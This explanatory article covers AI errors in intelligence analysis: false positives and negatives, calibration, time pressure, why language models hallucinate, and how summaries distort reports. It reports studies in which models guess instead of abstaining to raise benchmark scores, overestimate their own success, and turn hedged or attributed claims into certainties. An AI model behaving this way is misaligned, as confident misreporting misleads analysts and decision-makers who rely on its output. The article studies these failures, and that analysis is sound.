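# Errors of generative and predictive AI models in intelligence analysis under time pressure

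## What the models do in intelligence work, and how their errors are counted

Intelligence analysts turn collected information, such as satellite photographs, intercepted calls and accounts from human sources, into judgements that a commander or minister can act on. Intelligence services and armed forces now use two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) model for parts of that work. Generative models produce new text, images or speech. Those used in intelligence are mostly large language models, which analysts use to summarise, translate, answer questions and draft reports. Predictive models assign a score or label to a case, such as the probability that an object in a photograph is a missile launcher. Both kinds can be wrong while their output looks certain. The error may be a false positive (a threat, target or fact reported as present when it is not) or a false negative (a real one that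 is missing from the output).

### One report, from collection to decision

In *AI and Expertise*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or look at an enemy's missiles themselves, so they rely on others, first to observe these things and then to interpret them. A model can now do part of the work at both steps.

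During collection, a satellite photographs the vehicle park of an army base, and a listening station records a phone call by an officer there. Processing then makes this raw material usable. A predictive model marks one vehicle in the photograph as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.92, and a generative model transcribes and translates the call. The best-known American system for this stage is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. By Palantir's account, it takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar and signals intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes a screen on which yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The platform also handles text, about 6 million pages a day according to officials cited in Terrill's *US Marine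 Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

An analyst then compares the photograph and the call with older reporting on the unit. She may ask a language model to summarise a month of that reporting and write a first draft. The CIA plans to offer such help across its analysis platforms, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which cites Politico. The assistants' tasks include drafting, verifying findings and spotting trends. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said people will keep the important decisions. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (April 2026) reported that the agency had produced an intelligence report with no human involvement.

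The finished paragraph goes to a commander, who is by then several steps removed from the photograph and the recording. If he decides to strike, a predictive model may be used again, since Maven includes a recommender that proposes which aircraft or other platform, and which munition, to assign to each target. An early mistake becomes input to every later step. If the translation has "missiles" where the officer on the phone mentioned spare tyres, the summary and the draft will repeat the error, and the draft's grammar will not reveal it.

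### The scale of use in 2026

In the United States, spreading these tools is official policy. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, its third AI strategy in four years according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, set up seven projects, including GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give three million staff access to commercial language models at all classification levels. The memo calls for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, lists test and evaluation among the areas to clear of "blockers", and accepts that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining alignment. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million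 ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported that 1.7 million people had used the portal by September, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. Within days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a larger number from another official. A weekly count cannot exceed the total number of people who have ever logged in, so at least one of these figures is out of date or measures something else. Neither figure measures intelligence work, because much of the use is back-office and the portal's extension to secret and top-secret networks was still only planned. User counts for Maven are closer to a measure of intelligence use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), reporting from the same conference, put the rise at about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September, although Tom's Hardware had reported only some 20,000 active users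 in the spring.

### The four outcomes

Measuring how often a model errs requires cases where the truth is known. Suppose a model scores 200 vehicles in a set of photographs and flags the 25 that score above a chosen cut-off, called the threshold. Analysts later find out that 20 of the 200 vehicles were launchers and 180 were ordinary trucks.

| | Model flagged it | Model did not flag it | Total |
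|---|---|---|---|
| **Launcher** | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives | 20 |
| **Ordinary truck** | 9 false positives | 171 true negatives | 180 |
| **Total** | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Four rates follow from the table, and they differ in what they divide by.

- The *base rate* is the share of real cases among all cases, before any model comes in: 20 / 200, or 10%.
- The *detection rate* is the share of real cases that the model flags: 16 / 20, or 80%.
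- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly flags: 9 / 180, or 5%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real: 16 / 25, or 64%.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. Here 9 of the 25 alarms are false, more than a third, although a false-positive rate of 5% can sound like one false alarm in twenty. A commander looking at a flagged vehicle needs to know the precision. If a developer reports only the other two rates, the commander can't work it out, because precision also depends on the base rate and falls as launchers become rarer.

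Overall accuracy, the share of all 200 labels that are right, is 93.5% here (187 of 200). This figure is less useful than it looks, because a model that never flagged anything would reach 90% without finding any launchers.

### Counting errors in text

The table also applies to generative models, with some adjustment, because the cases are now facts. Suppose the source reports contain twelve facts that matter to the analyst's question, and the model's summary makes ten statements. Nine match facts in the sources, and the tenth has no support there. The tenth is a hallucination, a plausible but false or unsupported statement. It acts as a false positive because a reader will believe something is there that is not. The three facts missing from the summary are omissions, which act as false negatives. Precision is 9 / 10, or 90%, and the detection rate is 9 / 12, or 75%.

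The table's cell for true negatives stays empty because there is no limit to the false statements that the summary rightly did not make. Free text therefore has no false-positive rate in the strict sense. A published "hallucination rate" has a different denominator, usually the number of statements or of whole answers. Two such rates are comparable only if the evaluators used the same denominator.

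The effect of an error also depends on its content. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* describes a chatbot-assisted report that raised an alarm by wrongly placing nuclear weapons materials on a Chinese ship. A hallucination can also hide a threat, for example by falsely claiming that inspectors had searched a ship and found nothing.

A wrong date in a summary can cause either a false alarm or a missed threat. The reader sees a movement that is not happening if the summary dates last year's convoy to yesterday, and dismisses a real one if it makes the opposite mistake. A date that is off by a week may cause both errors, because the watch goes out on the wrong day and the right day is left uncovered. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance whether the thing to detect is the fact or the threat that the fact bears on.

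### Three things called confidence

The vehicle's score of 0.92 in the example is confidence in the first sense, a *numerical probability* that a model computes. Language models also compute probabilities, but for each possible next word or part of a word. These probabilities indicate how the text is likely to continue, not directly whether the finished sentence is true, and users seldom see them.

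Confidence in the second sense is the *certainty of the wording*. "A launcher is at the base" is more certain than "a launcher may be at the base", whatever calculation or evidence lies behind it. American intelligence agencies have tried to pin such wording down. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, ties expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability:

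| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The probability scale excludes 0 and 100 percent. If a language model writes that a launcher "is" at the base and the analyst does not restore the uncertainty, the draft expresses a certainty that the scale does not allow.

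The third sense is *analytic confidence*, the analyst's judgement of how good the evidence behind an assessment is. Under the directive, it may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It is separate from the likelihood of the event. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can put heads at 50% with high confidence, while someone who knows nothing about a foreign election between two candidates may also say 50%, but with hardly any confidence. To keep them apart, the directive forbids stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A compliant text might read: "The launcher will probably leave the base within two days. We have low confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one intercepted call." The separation is less tidy in practice, because the directive gives percentages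 for likelihood but no criteria for high, moderate or low confidence.

The detector's score, the draft's wording and the evidence can suggest different levels of confidence about a single vehicle. For example, the detector may give a score of 0.92 and the draft may identify the vehicle without qualification, when the only evidence is one blurred photograph and a machine translation that no linguist has checked. A commander who receives only the draft's sentence has to guess at the score and the evidence. Even a high score would not help him much, because it is no substitute for a second source.

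### Calibration

Stated probabilities can be tested against outcomes. A model or person is calibrated when stated confidence matches accuracy. If a source makes ten claims with 80% confidence each and about eight turn out true, its confidence was right. If only five do, it was overconfident, and if all ten do, it may have been too cautious. Wording can be checked the same way using the directive's scale, on which between 55 and 80% of the events that an agency calls "likely" should happen. Analytic confidence cannot be checked this way because it describes the evidence, not how often something will occur.

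Ten claims are enough to illustrate the idea but too few to test it. By chance, even a perfectly calibrated source would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer right about 12% of the time. An evaluator needs hundreds of claims with known outcomes, but in intelligence the outcome often stays unknown for years.

Calibration is also not enough to make a model useful. A model that gave each of the 200 vehicles a 10% chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated, because 10% of them are launchers, but it could not distinguish launchers from trucks.

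### What time pressure means

One source of time pressure in intelligence work is a deadline set by events, such as a ship docking on Thursday or a launcher driving off. An assessment that arrives afterward is worthless, however good it is. The directive therefore has a separate standard for timeliness, which requires analysis to reach its customers in time for them to act on it. It also lets analysts apply the other standards in a way that suits the "production timeline", which leaves room to apply them less thoroughly when time is short.

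The other source of time pressure is volume, because more items arrive than people can check, even if no single item is urgent. At two minutes a page, one person could read 240 pages in an eight-hour day, so reading Maven's 6 million pages in a day would take 25,000 people. Nobody intends to read them all, so most of that text is processed only by a model.

In war the two usually occur together. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, or about one target every three minutes. This average shows the rate at which checks had to finish, but not how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work in parallel and some of the targets may have been on file before the war. Tom's Hardware relays a figure from the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence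 Agency of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and a separate report that some 20 people in one Army corps matched the targeting output of a cell of 2,000 in the Iraq war. If those 20 had to review recommendations at that rate, each would have 72 seconds per item. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different settings.

A shortage of time is distinct from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, which can occur even when there is plenty of time. Faster drafting may not relieve the shortage. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent his team built for the 2026 football World Cup cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. He said this gave officials more time to coordinate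 their response, which is true for a single report. But suppose that checking a draft against its sources still takes ten minutes. One person using such a tool could then produce 40 drafts an hour, but one checker could clear only six of them.

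## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

A language model usually states a false date in the same tone as a correct one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation of why it states false dates. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text, which yields a *base model* that can continue almost any passage plausibly. In post-training, they adjust the base model with examples, human ratings and automatic tests until it answers questions usefully. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces falsehoods even when every training text is true. They then argue that the usual tests give developers little reason to remove those falsehoods later.

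### From writing statements to judging them

The proof rests on the idea that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues set up an imaginary quiz called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are true statements and half are falsehoods picked at random. One can use any language model to answer the quiz by counting a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods.

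A small example shows how the quiz relates to writing. Suppose the only possible texts are sentences that each state a birthday for one of 1,000 army officers, so 1,000 sentences are true and 364,000 are false. The training texts are all correct but cover only 800 officers. A well-fitted base model gives each of those 800 true sentences a probability of 1/1,000. It has the names of the other 200 officers but not their birthdays, and it can't infer them because birthdays follow no pattern. It therefore spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of those 200 officers.

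In the quiz, this model wrongly rejects the 200 true sentences whose dates it lacks, because it assigns each a probability of 1/365,000, just under the cutoff of 1/364,000. It classifies every other sentence correctly. The 200 sentences are 20% of the true half of the quiz, so its overall error rate is 10%. When the same model writes sentences, one in five is about an officer whose date it lacks, and nearly all of those give a wrong date, so its error rate in writing is almost 20%.

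The general result, for any base model and any error-free training texts, is a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

- The *error rate* is the probability that a text written by the model is false.
- The *misclassification rate* is the share of quiz items that the model judges wrongly. The factor of 2 appears because true statements fill only half the quiz.
- *|V| / |E|* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. It allows for lucky guesses and is 1/364, or about 0.3%, in the example.
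- *δ* (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text that those statements make up. In the example both are 80%, so δ is zero.

The bound for the officers is therefore 20% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

The last term also shows how a model could avoid the errors. If it wrote "I don't know" for the 200 officers, it would make no errors, but all of its probability would lie above the cutoff, compared with 80% of the real text. δ would then be 20 percentage points, and the bound would fall below zero. Pretraining discourages this solution because developers score a base model by the probability it gave to each real text, and whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would improve that score. Training therefore tends to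 shrink δ, and a base model with a small δ has to make the errors.

### Facts that appear once in training

The example gave the number of missing birthdays, but in practice nobody can count the facts that a training set lacks. Kalai and colleagues therefore estimate their share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. If many of the species in a birdwatcher's notebook appear only once, there are probably many others she has yet to see.

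They apply this to what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer that nobody could infer from other facts. The *singleton rate*, s, is the share of training examples whose question occurs, with an answer, exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. The third term allows for bad luck in the sampling of facts.

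Suppose a base model is trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them concern a person whose birthday appears only once. The second term of the lower bound is then 2/364, or 0.5%, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.5%. Subtracting both from 20% shows that a calibrated model must give a false birthday in at least about 18% of its answers. By the theorem's upper bound, some calibrated model could keep its errors to about 20.1%, so in this setting the singleton rate nearly determines the lowest achievable error rate. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone exceeds 90%, so the lower bound no longer guarantees any minimum error rate.

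Models rarely get frequently repeated facts wrong, such as the capitals of countries. The name of a deputy commander mentioned in one local newspaper is much closer to a singleton. The theorem's error rate applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training texts. An analyst probably asks about obscure officers and sites more often than they come up in those texts, in which case the model will lack the answer to a larger share of her questions.

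### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training texts and a single way of writing each fact. They expect more errors where either assumption fails, which makes the bound conservative. The singleton result also assumes that facts are arbitrary, but most are not. For example, a reader can often infer a unit's equipment from its type. The result concerns what a model can reproduce from training, so it has little relevance to summaries of a document the user has supplied, where the needed fact is in the model's input.

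The theorem's largest restriction is that it covers only calibrated models, which in practice means base models, while analysts use post-trained ones. The theorem also does not show that hallucination is unavoidable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, likewise states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain.

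Kalai's result and a 2024 proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, *Hallucination is Inevitable*, seem to conflict but are compatible, because they define hallucination differently. As Cossio (2025) explains in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the proof constructs, for any computable language model, a set of questions and answers that contradict that model's outputs. Each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. Kalai's definition is more useful to an analyst, since an admitted gap does much less harm than an invented fact. The 2024 proof also does not show how often a model will err on questions that people actually ask.

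Language models can hallucinate because they are badly suited to a task, as well as because they lack facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. Language models process text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

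Some answers are too hard for a model to compute. Even if the training texts always gave the right plaintext for an encrypted message, a calibrated base model that could not break the cipher would almost always produce plausible but wrong plaintexts. A model can also repeat false statements from its training texts, or make errors when a question differs too much from anything in training, which is called distribution shift.

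### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it does not know something, and it does remove some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because developers compete on benchmarks, standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. "I don't know" then earns the same as a wrong answer, so a model raises its average score by guessing whenever it has some chance of being right.

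On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A answers 70 correctly and abstains on the other 30. Model B gives the same 70 correct answers but guesses at the other 30 and gets 6 right. A developer who chooses by score will release B, which scores 76 to A's 70, even though B stated 24 falsehoods and A stated none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a helpful-looking answer that contains hallucinations.

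Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to announce the price in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence level. Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. A model that maximises its score will therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds t.

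For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper gives 2 by mistake, which would set the break-even confidence at two thirds. At 90% confidence, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. At 60% it loses 0.6, and at exactly 75% it averages 0, the same as abstaining. Under this rule Model A still scores 70, while Model B falls to 76 − 24 × 3, or 4.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested four leading models of 2025 under scoring rules that penalize wrong answers: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test used SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, with stated confidence thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per wrong answer. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough.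 At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the instructions made it worthwhile to answer only above 75% confidence.

The same experiment tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking at accuracy would reject it. With the penalties stated in the question, it raised the score of every model at every penalty level. This supports the claim that grading affects which safeguards look worth adopting. But nobody in the study retrained a model under the new rules, so it remains untested whether different benchmarks would produce models that hallucinate less.

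### Why the wording does not reveal a guess

Grammar, spelling and the layout of a report follow patterns that recur millions of times in training, so a base model reproduces them well even when it lacks the fact a sentence is supposed to state. In the officers example, the words "was born on" are nearly certain in every sentence, and the uncertainty is all in the date. For an officer whose birthday the model lacks, each date has a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%. The software prints one date without showing the other 364 possibilities, so the reader sees a sentence identical in form to one whose date had a probability of 99%.

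Repeating a question can show how much a model's answers vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen one precise date and no sign that the answers varied.

A model could in principle state its uncertainty, but post-training has to teach it when to do so, and right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for a hedge. Post-training can also make a model's probabilities less accurate. In 2023, OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward preferred answers, the probability the model gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right. Afterwards the match was clearly worse. Pretraining rewards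 a model for probabilities that fit the text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for the answers it produces, so reinforcement learning does not inherently keep the probabilities accurate.

Some loss of calibration in the theorem's sense (a larger δ) is desirable. A model that says "I don't know" where its training texts would have given a date has a large δ and makes fewer errors. But users need a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy, and post-training can increase δ without achieving that.

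### Guesses on incomplete questions

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the wording of a model's answer warns the reader. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out whom or what it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions in May 2026. Two of the researchers scored 5,620 responses, including 1,420 answers to these factual questions. The rest were responses to opinion questions and to tests of whether a user's stated identity changed the reply.

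When a question is missing its subject, the sensible response is usually to ask for it. The models asked or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases and answered the rest. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% for incomplete ones. This comparison is fairly strong because the questions were paired. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, 97 answers were right with the subject and wrong without it, while only 20 were wrong with it and right without it.

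Wrong answers were hedged about as rarely when the question was incomplete as when it was complete. Of all wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption about the missing subject or noted that something was missing.

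Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have accepted many errors. Sadi and colleagues measure how well cautious wording distinguished wrong answers from right ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more cautiously than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The models' AUROC was 0.56, where chance would give 0.5.

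The absolute error rates should not be applied to other settings. Many of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to draw false answers from models, and 14 referred to answer options that the models never saw. The gap remains without those 14, with error rates of 34.1% and 48.8%. The researchers also relabeled 247 replies after finding that both raters had counted requests for clarification as answers. All five models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and their instructions called for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The results fit the theory that grading encourages guessing, but they do not establish it as the cause.

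### Asking a model how sure it is

An analyst could also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own success at programming tasks, which a computer can check. In the first of three experiments, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short tasks before attempting any of them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger models in Anthropic's Claude family, but not in OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama families.

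The second experiment offered a model nine contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. Each contract paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failed one, which is the grading rule above with t = 0.5. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and they ran 512 such sequences. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every contract and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. Every model's choices were roughly rational given its own estimates of success, so the inflated estimates reduced their earnings.

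In the third experiment, models worked through 499 longer software repairs and updated their estimate of the chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as the work advanced, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no better at predicting success than those that did not. These results are for code, which has little in common with intelligence reporting, but they suggest that a high estimate given halfway through a long task is weak evidence that the task will succeed.

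A Carnegie Mellon team asked people and four chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tasks, including trivia, predictions of American football results and Academy Awards, and a game of identifying sketches. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the study, reports that both groups overestimated themselves beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93 on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as the people did.

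Gemini's result is an extreme case from an older model, and the study's data span two years of changing versions. Barkan and colleagues, who review the same study, report that the models' confidence judgements were typically about as accurate as people's or better. For an analyst, the important difference is in how people and chatbots adjust their confidence after answering. A colleague who has just done badly will usually lower her estimate, and she may also hesitate or frown while answering. Danny Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, pointed out that a chatbot offers few such cues.

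### Where newer models have improved

Newer models have improved in two ways, although there is little evidence on the models of 2026. One improvement is in abstention. Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its successor, GPT-5-mini, made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put the more reliable model second.

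The other improvement is in how many answers models get right. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. This was the highest score at the time. The site also gives the model a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. This is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, since at most 43% of all its answers could be wrong. On that reading, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to somewhat under 39% of all questions and admitted that it had no answer to only about 4 or 5%. The figures are second-hand and cover a single model, but they suggest that a model can get a record score on a knowledge test and still rarely admit when it does not know an answer.

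## Errors of generative models in summaries, translations and assessments

A model can distort reports when it summarises them, even though they are part of its input and it does not need to recall obscure facts from training. The errors fall into six main kinds, sorted by what happens to the source material. Four fictional reports can illustrate them, read by an analyst who wants to know whether an army is receiving drones.

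- 4 March: A dockworker says that crates from a freighter may hold drone engines. He has not looked inside.
- 6 March: A satellite photographs nine army trucks at a depot 40 kilometres inland.
- 9 March: A port official says that the crates hold farm pumps.
- 10 March: In an intercepted call, an officer orders the depot to be ready for a delivery by Friday.

| Error | What the model writes | Tends to produce |
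|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The crates carried an engine maker's labels." | False positive |
| Wrong attribution | "A port official said that the crates may hold drone engines." | False positive, because a better-placed source now seems to back the claim |
| Joining of unrelated items | "Nine army trucks collected the crates." | False positive |
| Altered date or sequence | "On 10 February, an officer ordered the depot to be ready by Friday." | False negative here, because the deadline seems long past |
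| Hedged claim restated as certain | "The crates hold drone engines." | False positive |
| Omission | Nothing about the officer's order | False negative |

The same kind of error can make a threat look stronger or weaker, depending on the content it affects. If the model left out the port official's explanation instead of the officer's order, the threat would look stronger. If the official had said that the crates "probably" hold pumps and the model dropped "probably", the analyst would read a tentative reassurance as a firm one.

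The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a coarser division that researchers often use. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, like the February date. An extrinsic one adds something that the source does not contain, like the labels, and may even be true. The difference affects how long a check takes. A reader can find the wrong date by looking at the report of 10 March, but has to read all four reports to establish that none mentions labels. Omission fits neither category, since every sentence in the summary may be correct.

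### Answers drawn from a set of documents

Journalists who search court filings and old news stories do work that resembles an analyst's. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three tools on such a task: ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers) and asked each tool five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular testimony. Each tool worked from 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100. One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

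Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both Gemini (6 of 15) and ChatGPT (4 of 10), and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15). The paper's results section swaps the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, but this doesn't change the percentages. With so few answers, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, and NotebookLM's lower rate could be due to chance.

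The tools rarely invented names or numbers, although they did fabricate several quotations. More often they overstated or misdescribed the source material. They reported a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. They also described documents as "written for a general audience" or intended for lawyers when nothing in the text supported this. In one of the five errors the researcher rated most severe, ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited.

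Lost attribution would be particularly harmful in intelligence, where a claim's credibility depends on its source's access and reliability. If a summary turns "a defector believes the plant is active" into "the plant is active", the analyst can no longer judge how much confidence the claim deserves, and checking names and dates would not catch the change.

### What source documents fix and what they leave

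Many document tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages. This reduces invented details because the model can copy a date, for example, from its input instead of guessing it.

Other errors can still occur at each step. The search may miss the relevant report or return one about a different depot. If the collection lacks the answer, the model may guess, as it would without documents. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model usually paraphrases it, and changing a subject, verb or qualifier can alter the meaning. Alansari and Luqman therefore rate abstractive summaries, which rephrase the source, as more prone to hallucination than extractive ones, which copy whole sentences. Copying the dockworker's sentence would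 keep his "may", but the summary could still leave out his admission that he had not looked inside.

Hagar and colleagues did not also ask their questions without documents, so their study shows which errors remain when a model has documents, but not how much the documents reduce invention. Retrieval alone does not explain why NotebookLM did better, since ChatGPT's document feature also uses retrieval. Hagar and colleagues attribute the difference to NotebookLM's citations. A citation makes checking quicker, but it only shows where a claim supposedly comes from, so the reader still has to compare the claim with the source's wording.

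### Hedges that disappear

A model can change how certain a claim sounds even when it rewrites a single sentence. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. One report mentioned a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an abnormality, and Qwen3, a small model, restated it as the cause. To measure such changes at scale, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini compare each original with its rewrite, without labels showing which was which. Its judgements matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did, though the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

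Depending on the model and task, between 12.5 and 75.3% of rewrites changed the certainty of the original. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, with exceptions such as Llama 3.3, which lowered it more often in the radiology sentences. Models changed certainty most often when rewriting findings as news, in 44 to 75% of rewrites, compared with 24% of news texts that people had written about the same findings. Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 56% of its news rewrites, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

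Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own paraphrases of radiology sentences, the share with raised certainty grew from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. An intelligence report may be rewritten several times as it passes from translation to summary to draft.

The rates were much lower for whole documents, at 15 to 25% of claims in academic abstracts and 2 to 5% of sentences in radiology reports. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) obtained far higher figures from clinical text. They marked 9,184 places in 1,200 documents where a phrase such as "possible" or "no evidence of" qualified a medical finding, and had three models write handover summaries for clinicians. Of the findings that remained in the summaries, the models stated 38 to 42% as definite and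 kept the original level of certainty for only 43 to 46%.

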